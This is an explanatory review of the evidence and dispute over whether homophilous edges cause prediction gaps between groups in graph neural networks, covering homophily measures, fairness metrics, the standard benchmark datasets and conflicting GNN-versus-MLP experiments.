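# Same-group edges and bias in graph neural networks: the evidence and the dispute over cause

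## Graphs, groups and the measures of bias

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for linked items. To predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan, it combines the person's own record with the records of their contacts. Since about 2021, a number of researchers have argued that using contacts' records can widen the differences between groups in a GNN's predictions. People tend to have ties with others of their own group, and the differences seem to be larger where most ties stay inside groups. *FairProp* (2026), which proposes a fairer kind of GNN, states that the model's internal description of each person can become highly correlated with the person's group, because mixing contacts' data amplifies a bias already present in the ties.

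GNNs have uses in credit scoring, recidivism prediction and recommender systems. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, worried that such bias would limit the use of GNNs in ranking job applicants and predicting crime rates. Deleting the column that records race or gender does little to remove the bias because, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, other features usually allow a model to predict the missing one. A list of contacts can also reveal a person's group, because someone whose contacts nearly all belong to one group probably belongs to it too.

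The claim comes in different versions, which need different evidence. The mildest is that a GNN shows a wider gap between groups than a feature-only model on the same data. The feature-only model, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, uses each person's record and ignores the ties between people. Dai and Wang made this comparison and concluded that graph structure aggravates discrimination. Another version is that a model becomes more biased as the share of same-group ties rises. In *FMP*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) narrowed this version. In their analysis, same-group ties make group membership easier to infer from the model's internal representations only when their share is high enough.

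The strongest version of the claim is causal. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that the mixing step pushes the representations of the two groups further apart and so ties predictions too closely to group membership. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, cite work that calls homophily, the tendency of like to link with like, a root cause of unfairness in GNNs, though they think the field relies too heavily on homophily. Evidence for a milder version does not by itself support the causal one. GNNs could show wider gaps than MLPs on every graph without those gaps growing with homophily. Even if the gaps did grow with homophily, that could be only because homophilous graphs also differ in other ways.

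### Ten loan applicants

A graph consists of nodes and edges. In the graphs discussed here, a node is usually a person and an edge is a tie between two people, such as a friendship. Each node has features, like the columns of a data table, and a label, which is the true value the model has to predict. Each node also has a sensitive attribute s, coded 0 or 1, that records its group, and researchers compare predictions across the two groups. Node classification is the task of predicting nodes' labels, and link prediction, which Marey and colleagues study, is the task of predicting which pairs of nodes will connect.

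What sets a GNN apart is aggregation, also known as message passing. In its simplest form each node replaces its feature value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values:

hᵢ = (xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ) / (dᵢ + 1)

Here xᵢ is the node's own value, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and dᵢ is the number of neighbours.

For example, ten people apply for a loan, six from group A (s = 0) and four from group B (s = 1), with 20 edges among them. The only feature is years in their current job, and the label is whether the person would repay. A crude model approves everyone whose averaged value is at least 5.

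| Person | Years in job | Neighbours | Average after one step | Would repay | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7 | A2, A3, A4, A5 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A2 | 8 | A1, A3, A5, A6 | 5.8 | yes | yes |
| A3 | 9 | A1, A2, A6 | 6.75 | yes | yes |
| A4 | 4 | A1, A5, A6, B1, B2 | 5.3 | no | yes |
| A5 | 2 | A1, A2, A4, A6, B3 | 4.3 | no | no |
| A6 | 3 | A2, A3, A4, A5, B4 | 4.5 | no | no |
| B1 | 9 | B2, B3, A4 | 5.5 | yes | yes |
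| B2 | 7 | B1, B3, B4, A4 | 4.6 | yes | no |
| B3 | 2 | B1, B2, B4, A5 | 4.2 | no | no |
| B4 | 1 | B2, B3, A6 | 3.25 | no | no |

B2 has seven years in the job and would repay. The four neighbours have 9, 2, 1 and 4 years, so the average is (7 + 9 + 2 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 4.6, and the model refuses the loan. A feature-only model with the same cut-off would use only B2's own 7 years and approve it. That model would classify all ten applicants correctly. The numbers here were chosen to produce this error. With different numbers, averaging could correct mistakes instead of introducing them, which is the reason for using a GNN.

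In each layer, a real GNN also multiplies the features by a weight matrix fitted to the labelled nodes, and usually applies a non-linear function. Designs differ in how they combine a node's features with its neighbours'. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (Loveland and Koutra, 2024) analyses a version that simply adds them up. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard GNN, gives the tie between i and j the weight 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), so a neighbour with many ties counts for less.

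A second layer repeats the step on the averaged values, which brings in neighbours of neighbours. B2's value then draws on seven of the other nine people, all except A2 and A3. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) approximates the result of L layers as ÃᴸXW, where Ã is the matrix of tie weights, X the features and W the learned weights. One person's influence on another then depends on the number and strength of the paths of ties between them.

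### Why ties follow group lines

Sociologists documented homophily long before GNNs existed. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed the research and found that race and ethnicity divide personal networks most strongly, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender in roughly that order. Some of this homophily results from group size, since members of a large majority will mostly meet each other whatever they prefer. McPherson and colleagues call that part baseline homophily and the excess over it inbreeding homophily. One source of the excess is that people make friends where they live, at school and at work, and those places are themselves segregated. *Social capital II* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) used the friendships of 70.3 million US Facebook users to study the separation between richer and poorer people. It attributed about half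 of the separation to belonging to different schools, neighbourhoods, churches and other groups, and the other half to befriending across class lines less often than the mix within those groups would allow.

A mild preference for one's own group also grows into a strongly divided network when people befriend the friends of their friends, a process that Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018) modelled in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*. For example, with two equal groups and 80% of everyone's ties inside their own group, a friend of a friend belongs to one's own group with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, against 0.5 for a person picked at random. An edge therefore reflects much more than personal preference, and can also carry information about address, schooling and income, some of which bears on whether a person repays a loan.

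### Measuring homophily

Sensitive homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same sensitive attribute. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, with E for the set of edges,

ε_sens = (number of edges (i, j) with sᵢ = sⱼ) / |E|

In the toy graph 11 edges run within group A, 5 within B and 4 between the groups, so sensitive homophily is 16/20 = 0.80. That sounds high, but the figure means little until one knows what it would be if edges ignored groups. If one group has share p of the nodes, both ends of a random edge fall in that group with probability p² and both in the other with probability (1 − p)², which gives the chance level

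p² + (1 − p)²

For a 60:40 split this is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The formula lets a person pair with themselves. Without self-pairs, ten people split 60:40 form 21 same-group pairs out of 45, or 0.47, but the difference is negligible in large graphs. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows that the raw share of same-group edges can be misleading. In random graphs whose edges form independently of group, the expected share is 0.5 if the groups split 50:50 and 0.9608 if they split 98:2. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) calls the raw share unreliable for comparing networks of different composition.

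One correction, adjusted homophily, subtracts the chance level from the observed share of same-group edges and divides by the largest possible difference. It computes chance from each group's share of edge ends rather than its share of nodes, which matters when one group is better connected. In the toy graph, members of A hold 26 of the 40 edge ends, so chance rises to 0.545 and adjusted homophily is (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.56. Mironov and Prokhorenkova credit the measure with a constant baseline across group sizes, although they show that deleting a between-group edge can lower the score. Saxena and colleagues, however, describe it as severely biased when groups are unequal. A cruder check, comparing the raw share with its chance level, catches the worst errors.

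Label homophily is the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same true label. The toy graph has 10 such edges, so its label homophily is 0.50, which is also the chance level for five people who would repay and five who would not. Its edges therefore mostly join people in the same group but are unrelated to repayment. In real graphs, the two kinds of homophily are rarely this distinct and can be hard to separate.

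Either kind also has a local version, which uses only the edges of a single node. For node i,

hᵢ = (neighbours of i that share i's attribute) / dᵢ

Three of B2's four neighbours belong to group B, so B2's local sensitive homophily is 0.75, but only one of the four would repay, so its local label homophily is 0.25. Across the graph, local sensitive homophily ranges from 0.60 for A4 to 1.00 for A1, A2 and A3. In *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue that local figures matter more for GNNs than figures for the whole graph, because GNNs usually have only one or two layers and so never use most of the graph when they classify a node.

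Homophily also does not measure how much influence an edge has or how well connected each group is. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* treats a same-group edge as likely to spread bias only if its position also gives it strong influence on message passing. Marey and colleagues list a dozen other ways in which a graph can favour one group, most of them differences in how central, well connected or easily reached its members are. One of their measures is the difference between the groups' average number of ties, divided by the overall average. For the toy graph this is (4.33 − 3.5) / 4 = 0.21 in favour of A, a difference that the figure of 0.80 does not show.

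### Measuring the gap in predictions

Most studies of bias in GNNs report two numbers. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the groups in the rate of positive predictions ŷ:

ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|

The toy model approves 4 of 6 people in A and 1 of 4 in B, or 67% against 25%, so ΔSP is 42 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap restricts the comparison to people whose true label y is positive:

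ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

Hardt and colleagues introduced the criterion behind ΔEO with lending in mind. It requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Among those who would repay, the toy model approves 3 of 3 in A and 1 of 2 in B, so ΔEO is 50 points. The feature-only model, which classifies everyone correctly, approves half of each group and has a gap of zero on both measures.

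With so few people, a single decision can change the measures a lot. If the model had also approved B2, ΔSP would have been 17 points and ΔEO zero. The toy graph also shows why the different versions of the claim should be kept separate. The GNN is more biased than the feature-only model here, which is consistent with the mildest version. But deleting A4's two ties to group B raises sensitive homophily from 0.80 to 0.89 and lowers ΔSP from 42 points to 25, because A4 no longer benefits from two long-serving neighbours and the model now refuses that loan. ΔEO stays at 50. An invented example is not evidence about real graphs, but it does show that the gap doesn't have to grow with homophily.

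### What the gaps leave out

Both formulas take an absolute value, so they do not show which group fares worse. They also do not distinguish favourable positive predictions, such as loan approvals, from unfavourable ones, such as forecasts of reoffending. Both measure only the difference between two rates, so approval rates of 92% and 50% give the same ΔSP as rates of 42% and zero, even though the ratios differ. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the toy graph the ratio is 0.25/0.67, or 38%.

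A model can have a large ΔSP without making any mistakes. If the five people the toy model approves were exactly the five who would repay, the model would be perfect and ΔEO would be zero, but ΔSP would still be 42 points because 67% of A and 25% of B would repay. Whenever such rates differ between groups, as they do in much real data, a model with zero ΔSP must make errors. If a model approves the same share q of both groups, its error rate in each group is at least the distance between q and that group's true rate, so the two error rates add up to at least the difference in true rates, here 42 points. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves this bound and shows that no better one is possible. Hardt and colleagues add that a lender could reach parity by approving reliable payers in one group and unreliable ones in the other.

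ΔEO avoids that problem because a perfect model always scores zero on it, but it has a similar problem with imperfect models. A lender may apply a single cut-off to everyone's estimated chance of repaying. If the reliable payers in one group mostly have estimates far above the cut-off and those in the other group have estimates close to it, more reliable payers in the second group will be refused loans, and ΔEO will be large even though the same rule applies to everyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality, and concludes that differences in error rates often reflect the groups' distributions of risk more than the quality of the decisions. Small gaps can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites an experiment on hiring data in which resampling appeared to bring parity on the usual measures,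 while data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

ΔSP and ΔEO do not show why a gap exists, which is their most serious omission for the dispute over GNNs. Both depend only on predictions, true labels and group membership, so the edges appear in neither formula. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, and proved that none of them can distinguish between certain situations in which group, features and outcome depend on one another in different ways. A ΔSP of 42 points could come from the edges, the features, the labels or all of them together, and a researcher has to compare models or alter the data to find out which.

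## The standard datasets and how their graphs were made

Where a graph's edges came from affects what a comparison of models can reveal about the source of a gap. Studies of bias in GNNs often use the same six graphs, which *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) examines one by one. In Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA, the edges record ties that people formed themselves on a social network. German, Bail and Credit began as tables with no ties between rows, and researchers drew an edge between two rows if their features were similar. The sizes below come from that paper, which counts each edge once.

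| Dataset | Node | Edge | Nodes | Edges | Sensitive attribute | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Social network user | Friendship | 67,797 | 617,958 | Region | Working field |
| Pokec-n | Social network user | Friendship | 66,569 | 517,047 | Region | Working field |
| NBA | Basketball player | Twitter link | 403 | 10,621 | Nationality | Salary above median |
| German | Bank client | Similar credit account | 1,000 | 21,742 | Gender | Good or bad credit risk |
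| Bail | Defendant | Similar criminal record and demographics | 18,876 | 311,870 | Race | Bail or no bail |
| Credit | Credit card user | Similar purchases and payments | 30,000 | 1,421,858 | Age | Payment default |

### Ties that people formed: Pokec and NBA

Dai and Wang made the first three graphs. Pokec is, by their account, the most popular social network in Slovakia, and they used an anonymised copy of the whole network from 2012. User profiles include gender, age, hobbies, education and working field. They took two provinces, kept the users who lived in two major regions of each, and named the samples Pokec-z and Pokec-n. The task is to predict a user's working field, and the sensitive attribute is region.

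This sampling helps produce Pokec's very high sensitive homophily. Friendships would follow region to some extent in any sample, but keeping only two regions also removes every friend who lives elsewhere. For example, if someone has six friends in their own region, one in the other chosen region and three in the rest of the country, 60% of their ties in the full network are within their region. In the sample, which drops the other three, the share rises to six out of seven, or 86%.

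The Pokec label merges users' many fields of work into two classes, which Qian and colleagues criticise as an oversimplification. A positive prediction therefore means that the model placed someone in one class of occupations rather than the other. Neither class is obviously better to be in, so a statistical parity gap on Pokec is harder to interpret as harm than a gap in loan approvals.

For NBA, Dai and Wang started from a table of about 400 players on the dataset-sharing site Kaggle, with performance statistics for the 2016–17 season, age, nationality and salary. They added the players' links on Twitter and divided nationality into US and overseas. Only about 107 of the 403 players are from overseas, so a test set with half of all players contains roughly 53 of them. If half of those earn more than the median, changing the prediction for one of these high earners moves the overseas group's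 true positive rate, which is used to calculate the equal opportunity gap, by nearly four percentage points.

Pokec and NBA are especially useful for the dispute over cause because their edges do not come from the feature table. Deleting the hobbies column, for example, would leave every friendship in place. Edges and features are still correlated, since friends often share hobbies, but a researcher can change one without changing the other. However, Pokec-z and Pokec-n come from the same network by the same method, so a result that holds on both is weaker evidence than one that holds on two unrelated networks.

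### Edges computed from features: German, Bail and Credit

German describes 1,000 clients of a German bank, Bail describes defendants released on bail between 1990 and 2009, and Credit describes credit card users. Qian and colleagues trace the three graphs to a 2021 paper by Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, who introduced a fairness method called NIFTY. Graphs of this kind are known as similarity graphs. Some rule f takes the feature table X and returns the edges A:

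A = f(X)

The rule might join every pair of rows whose similarity exceeds a threshold, or join each row to its ten nearest neighbours. Either way, the edges add no information to the table. A GNN's predictions depend on X and A, but A is computed from X, so they depend on X alone. They differ from a feature-only model's predictions because the prediction for one client also depends on the rows of similar clients.

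Because the edges depend on the features, the effects of the two can't be separated. Qian and colleagues found a wider gap between men and women on German with a GNN than with an MLP. Edges between women and between men may have pulled the two groups apart, or the model may have picked up differences already present in their accounts. But the edges join women to women because their accounts look alike, so both explanations describe the same fact. Removing the features that differ by gender and applying the similarity rule again would change the edges as well.

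A researcher can still move edges by hand and observe how a model responds, although the edited graph is no longer a similarity graph. A similarity graph can show how averaging over similar rows affects a gap, which is useful to a bank that builds one, but it cannot show how friendships affect a gap. This limit is easy to overlook because papers sometimes describe these datasets as if they recorded relationships. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026), which repeats earlier experiments, lists German and Credit among its social graphs and calls the edges of Credit "credit relationships".

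The sensitive attribute may also have helped determine the edges. According to Zhu and colleagues, gender is one of the node attributes in German, and defendants in Bail share an edge if they have similar criminal records and demographics. Neither they nor Qian and colleagues specify whether gender or race counted towards similarity. If either did, part of any sensitive homophily would result from the rule used to create the edges.

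Qian and colleagues also object that such edges are of little use for prediction. The edges repeat the similarity already in the features, so they give a GNN no new information, and they may add noise that makes its predictions less fair. A benchmark where the graph doesn't help is a poor place to study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, since the simplest remedy is to ignore the graph.

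### Sensitive homophily and its chance level

Neither Dai and Wang nor Qian and colleagues report the sensitive homophily of these graphs, but it can be calculated from their counts. Dai and Wang count 882,765 edges in Pokec-z, of which 842,961 join users from the same region, a share of 0.95. The larger region has 1.84 times as many users as the smaller one, or 65% of the total, so if edges joined users at random, the expected share would be 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.54.

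The similarity graphs take one more step. Qian and colleagues sort edges into ten types, according to the group and label of the two nodes, and report what share of the edges belongs to each type. Adding up the six types whose ends share a sensitive attribute gives, for German,

0.059 + 0.308 + 0.030 + 0.076 + 0.246 + 0.085 = 0.80

The last number in the sum depends on correcting a misprint. The paper lists the eighth type, E8, as an edge between a node with s = 1 and label 0 and a node with s = 0 and label 1. That duplicates the ninth type, while the list lacks edges between the two labels within group 1. The paper records effects for E8 on exactly the two kinds of node in group 1, so E8 must be the missing type. Without E8, the sum for German would be 0.72. Zhu and colleagues report 0.81 for German, which supports the correction. They report 0.52 for Bail and 0.97 for Credit.

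The last column of the following table is a variant of adjusted homophily, which measures the excess of same-group edges over chance as a share of the largest possible excess. This variant calculates chance from each group's share of nodes. All the figures are calculated from the two papers' edge and group counts.

| Dataset | Sensitive homophily | Chance level | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|
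| Pokec-z | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Pokec-n | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Credit | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| NBA | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Bail | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Credit and Pokec-n have the same raw figure for different reasons. One age group makes up 91% of the people in Credit, so edges placed without regard to age would score 0.84. That leaves so little room above chance that small discrepancies matter. The 0.97 that Zhu and colleagues report would raise Credit's last figure from 0.74 to 0.82. NBA's 0.73 is also closer to chance than it seems, because almost three quarters of the players are American.

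Bail's edges hardly follow race. Zhu and colleagues say that all three similarity graphs have higher sensitive homophily and infer that message passing can worsen unfairness on them, but the premise is wrong for Bail. If a GNN shows a wider gap than an MLP there, an overall excess of same-group edges cannot explain it.

Label homophily, calculated from the same edge types, is 0.78 in Bail against a chance level of 0.53, 0.74 in Credit against 0.66, and 0.59 in German against 0.58. In German, two linked clients are hardly more likely to have the same credit risk than two clients picked at random, but they are much more likely to have the same gender. Loveland and Koutra argue that the similarity graphs are all highly homophilous by label and too uniform to reveal how fairness varies with homophily. They say such graphs can show only how averaging among like nodes amplifies an association between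 group and label. "Highly homophilous by label" describes Bail much better than German, but whole-graph averages cannot settle whether the graphs are too uniform, because Loveland and Koutra are concerned with variation between the nodes of a graph.

Comparing the six graphs can't show whether more homophily leads to larger gaps in predictions, because the graphs differ in too many other ways. Pokec-z has 168 times as many nodes as NBA, but its users have 18 neighbours on average, while the players in NBA have 53. The sensitive attribute and the label also differ. Any of these differences could affect the gap.

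### Different graphs under the same name

Two papers that report results on "Pokec-z" may not have used the same data. Dai and Wang report 882,765 edges for it, while Qian and colleagues report 617,958. The edge counts also differ for Pokec-n (729,129 against 517,047) and NBA (16,570 against 10,621), although the node counts match. A likely reason is that ties on Pokec and Twitter have a direction. If two people list each other, one count might include two edges and the other only one. The larger figure would then be between one and two times the smaller, as it is for all three datasets.

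If this is the reason, it makes little difference to Pokec's homophily. Dai and Wang count 39,804 edges between regions in Pokec-z. Even if merging mutual ties removed none of them, sensitive homophily in the smaller graph would still be 0.94.

Other discrepancies also seem to come from how edges were counted. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) lists 21,242 edges for NBA, exactly twice the number in Qian and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues list 22,242 edges for German, 500 more than Qian and colleagues. Linking each of the 1,000 clients to themselves and counting each loop as half an edge would produce that difference.

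Zhu and colleagues print the wrong sizes for Credit (3,327 nodes and 4,552 edges) and Bail (19,717 nodes and 44,324 edges). Those are the sizes of CiteSeer and PubMed, two networks of scientific papers often used to test GNNs, so the entries probably come from another table. The paper's sensitive homophily figures agree closely with the sums above, which suggests that the experiments used the right graphs.

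Differences in the features are harder to resolve. Loveland and Koutra note that one paper reports 59 features for Pokec and another reports 65, and that the code for preparing them is not openly available. Qian and colleagues' version has 69. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use 267 for Pokec-n and 278 for Pokec-z, with much smaller samples of 6,185 and 7,659 users. Sensitive homophily in these samples is still about 0.95, but a feature-only model trained on 267 columns is a different baseline from one trained on 59. The mildest version of the claim about GNNs depends on that baseline, so undocumented features could change its result even if the edges stayed the same.

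Loveland and Koutra also complain that Pokec provides labels and sensitive attributes for only about 1% of its users, with no way to recover the rest. This is hard to reconcile with Dai and Wang's paper, which sorts every edge in the graph by whether its ends are in the same region, and that required knowing everyone's region. Dai and Wang trained their models with just 500 labels and 200 known sensitive attributes because they wanted to study fairness when such information is scarce. The complaint about missing documentation is better founded, because without the sampling procedure nobody can check how the choice of regions affected the graph.

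The sensitive attribute also varies. Oldenburg and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2025 paper on link prediction by Mattos and colleagues, and found that its text, tables and code were inconsistent about whether the sensitive attribute for Pokec was gender or region. They followed the text and used gender. The choice matters because homophily depends on both the graph and the attribute. Sampling by region removes friends in other places, but gives no reason to expect friendships to divide by gender, so the figure of 0.95 does not carry over to the experiments by Oldenburg and colleagues.

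Papers also describe the label in Bail inconsistently. Qian and colleagues say it is whether a defendant gets bail, even though they describe everyone in the data as having been released on bail. Zhu and colleagues say the task is to predict whether a defendant is likely to commit a crime after release. A positive prediction would be good for the defendant under the first description and bad under the second.

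Loveland and Koutra raise a more basic problem with some datasets outside the standard six. To obtain more benchmarks, researchers have used graphs with no sensitive attribute, such as Chameleon and Squirrel, whose nodes are web pages, and have substituted a structural property of the nodes. Loveland and Koutra object that this confuses unfairness towards a social group with a GNN's ordinary tendency to perform better in some parts of a graph than in others. They also find Facebook's college networks unsuitable in their usual form, because the task is to predict gender, which leaves no other clear sensitive attribute.

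Similarity graphs are especially easy to change, since anyone can apply a new linking rule to the same table. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues rebuilt German by linking each client to the ten nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance, and replaced gender with age as the sensitive attribute. The smaller age group has 14.9% of the clients, so the share of same-group edges expected by chance is 0.149² + 0.851² = 0.746, which is also the sensitive homophily they report. Their version therefore has no excess of same-group edges, whereas the older version has more than half of the maximum possible excess. Because the linking rule and the attribute changed together, the comparison does not show which change removed the excess.

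The ten-neighbour rule does not always prevent homophily. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also applied it to Compas, a table of criminal offenders with race as the sensitive attribute, and the resulting graph has a sensitive homophily of 0.85 against a chance level of 0.50. They single out NBA and German as their most heterophilic graphs, meaning those whose edges most often join unlike nodes. NBA has the lower raw sensitive homophily of the two, at 0.72, but the higher relative to chance, because its chance level is 0.61 and its edges favour players of the same nationality.

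## Graph models compared with models that ignore edges

The claim that GNNs widen the gap between groups goes back to an experiment by Dai and Wang, who trained four models on Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA. The MLP received only the features. MLP-e added inputs from DeepWalk, a method that takes random walks along the edges and gives similar lists of numbers to nodes that the walks visit close together. The two GNNs were a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Training used 500 labelled users in each Pokec sample and 100 labelled players in NBA. The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy in per cent and the gaps in percentage points.

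| Dataset | Measure | MLP | MLP-e | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | ΔSP | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| | ΔEO | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| | Accuracy | 65.3 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Pokec-n | ΔSP | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| | ΔEO | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| | Accuracy | 63.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| NBA | ΔSP | 6.0 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| | ΔEO | 6.1 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 15.9 |
| | Accuracy | 63.6 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

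On both Pokec samples, the GCN's statistical parity gap (ΔSP) was more than two and a half times the MLP's. Results varied by only about one point between training runs, too little to explain the difference. The NBA results are less clear. The GCN's ΔSP was 1.9 points higher than the MLP's, but the two models' results varied by 1.3 and 1.5 points between runs, so the rise is within the noise. ΔEO rose by 11.7 points, but different predictions for about three high-earning overseas players would produce the whole rise.

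MLP-e does not average a node's features with its neighbours', yet its ΔSP on Pokec-n was 8.7, much closer to the GCN's 9.6 than to the MLP's 3.3. On Pokec-z it was about halfway between the two, and on NBA it was higher than the GCN's. At least part of the wider gap therefore seems to come from the information in the edges and not from aggregation. A user's position in the network reveals their region, and any model that receives the position can use it.

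Guo, Chu and Li (2023), in *Fair Attribute Completion on Graph with Missing Attributes*, report a similar pattern for ALFR and Debias, two feature-only methods whose training tries to remove information about the group. Adding DeepWalk inputs raised ΔSP by one to three points in all six comparisons. On Pokec-z, for example, ΔSP rose from 2.8 to 5.8 with ALFR and from 1.9 to 4.7 with Debias. Guo and colleagues conclude that the graph introduces unfairness of its own. Accuracy also rose by two to three points in each comparison.

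### Two later comparisons

Qian and colleagues compared an MLP with a GCN on all six standard datasets, and Jiang and colleagues did so on the three social graphs. Both teams ran each model five times. The table shows ΔSP for the MLP, then the GCN.

| Dataset | Dai and Wang | Qian and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 3.8 → 9.9 | 2.8 → 4.8 | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Pokec-n | 3.3 → 9.6 | 6.6 → 7.8 | 1.5 → 3.5 |
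| NBA | 6.0 → 7.9 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 22.4 → 23.7 |
| German | | 7.3 → 36.7 | |
| Bail | | 0.8 → 7.4 | |
| Credit | | 2.3 → 11.5 | |

The GCN has a wider gap than the MLP in eleven of the twelve comparisons. This is decent support for the mildest version of the claim, though several of the differences are small and the papers share datasets. The size of the difference also varies between papers. On Pokec-z, the GCN's gap is wider by 6.1 points in one paper, 2.0 in another and 1.6 in the third. The GCN's own gap on that dataset ranges from 3.3 to 9.9 points across the papers, which is a larger spread than the difference between the GCN and the MLP in any of them.

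Unlike Dai and Wang, Qian and colleagues considered the GCN about as fair as the MLP on Pokec-z and NBA, and argued that such small gaps leave little room to compare fairness methods. They also described the edges in all six datasets as uninformative. Their results support this for the similarity graphs, where the GCN was less accurate than the MLP on Bail and Credit and no better on German. But the edges do help on the three social graphs, where the GCN was between 2.7 and 4.7 points more accurate.

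### Why the papers disagree

One difference is the amount of training data. Dai and Wang used 500 labels for each Pokec sample, while Jiang and colleagues trained on half of the data. The extra labels helped the MLP much more than the GCN. On Pokec-n the MLP's accuracy was 63.1% in the first paper and 72.5% in the second, while the GCN's was 70.5% and 73.1%. A model with more labels can learn more from the features, so it depends less on the edges. The GCN's lead in accuracy therefore shrank from 7.4 points to 0.6, and its excess ΔSP shrank from 6.3 points to 2.0.

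But training data can't fully explain the difference. *BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also used half of the data for training and reported a ΔSP of 8.9 for a GCN on Pokec-z, close to Dai and Wang's 9.9 and far from the 3.3 of Jiang and colleagues.

Researchers also differ in when they stop training. A neural network goes through its training data many times, in passes called epochs. Accuracy and the gap between groups both change from epoch to epoch, so researchers have to choose which epoch's model to test. Qian and colleagues found three different rules for this choice in earlier code. One paper used two of them, one for its own method and the other for a competitor.

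The choice matters a great deal. When they trained FairGNN, the fairness method that Dai and Wang proposed, on NBA and chose the epoch with the lowest error on the validation data, ΔEO was 16.3. Another rule, which picks the fairest epoch above preset accuracy thresholds, gave a ΔEO of 1.0. A third, which picks the epoch with the best AUC, gave a perfect zero on both fairness measures, but only because the model predicted that no player earned more than the median. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, whatever cut-off it uses.)

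To make comparisons consistent, Qian and colleagues applied one rule of their own to every model, including the MLP. It works as follows:

1. For each epoch, record three performance scores on the validation data (accuracy, AUC and F1, which combines precision and recall) and add ΔSP to ΔEO.
2. Find the best value that each performance score reached in any epoch.
3. Keep the epochs in which all three scores are at least 95% of their best values, and choose the one with the smallest sum of gaps.
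4. Lower the bar to 94%, then 93%, and so on down to 90%, and switch to any newly admitted epoch with a smaller sum.

Suppose the best epoch has an accuracy of 70% and gaps that add up to 15 points, and an earlier epoch has an accuracy of 65% and gaps that add up to 4. The accuracy threshold starts at 66.5%, or 95% of the best, and the rule chooses the later epoch. When the threshold falls to 92% of the best, or 64.4%, the earlier epoch replaces it. The printed algorithm keeps lowering the threshold even after it finds an acceptable epoch, so the stricter thresholds don't affect the final choice. The rule selects the fairest epoch whose scores are all within 10% of the best.

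This probably explains why the GCN's gap on Pokec-z was 4.8 in this paper and 9.9 in Dai and Wang's, even though its accuracy was nearly the same (69.4% and 70.2%). A rule that favours fair epochs tends to reduce every model's gap, but not necessarily by the same amount.

### Models that give everyone the same answer

The rule distorts the results on Credit because it can favor a model that gives everyone the same prediction, which makes both gaps zero. In Credit, 77.9% of people have the same label, so a model that assigns that label to everyone is 77.9% accurate, compared with 73.6% for the GCN. If the model does this in some epoch and its AUC is close enough to the best, no other epoch can beat that one under the rule.

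The published averages show that this happened. The MLP's ΔSP on Credit was 2.26 with a standard deviation of 4.51, and its ΔEO was 1.78 with a standard deviation of 3.56. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers, computed by dividing by five, is at most twice their mean, and it reaches that limit only when four of them are zero. Both standard deviations here are about twice their means, so four of the five runs had no gap, and the fifth had a ΔSP of about 11.3. The accuracy figures, 76.91 with a standard deviation of 1.94, fit the same pattern, with four runs at 77.9% and one at 73.0%.

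In four runs, the MLP evidently put everyone in the majority class. In the only run in which it predicted both classes, its accuracy and gap were almost the same as the GCN's. The rise from 2.3 to 11.5 is therefore very little evidence about the effect of edges. The MLP ranked people more accurately than the GCN, with an AUC of 71.4 against 67.6, but in those four runs its estimates all fell on the same side of the cut-off.

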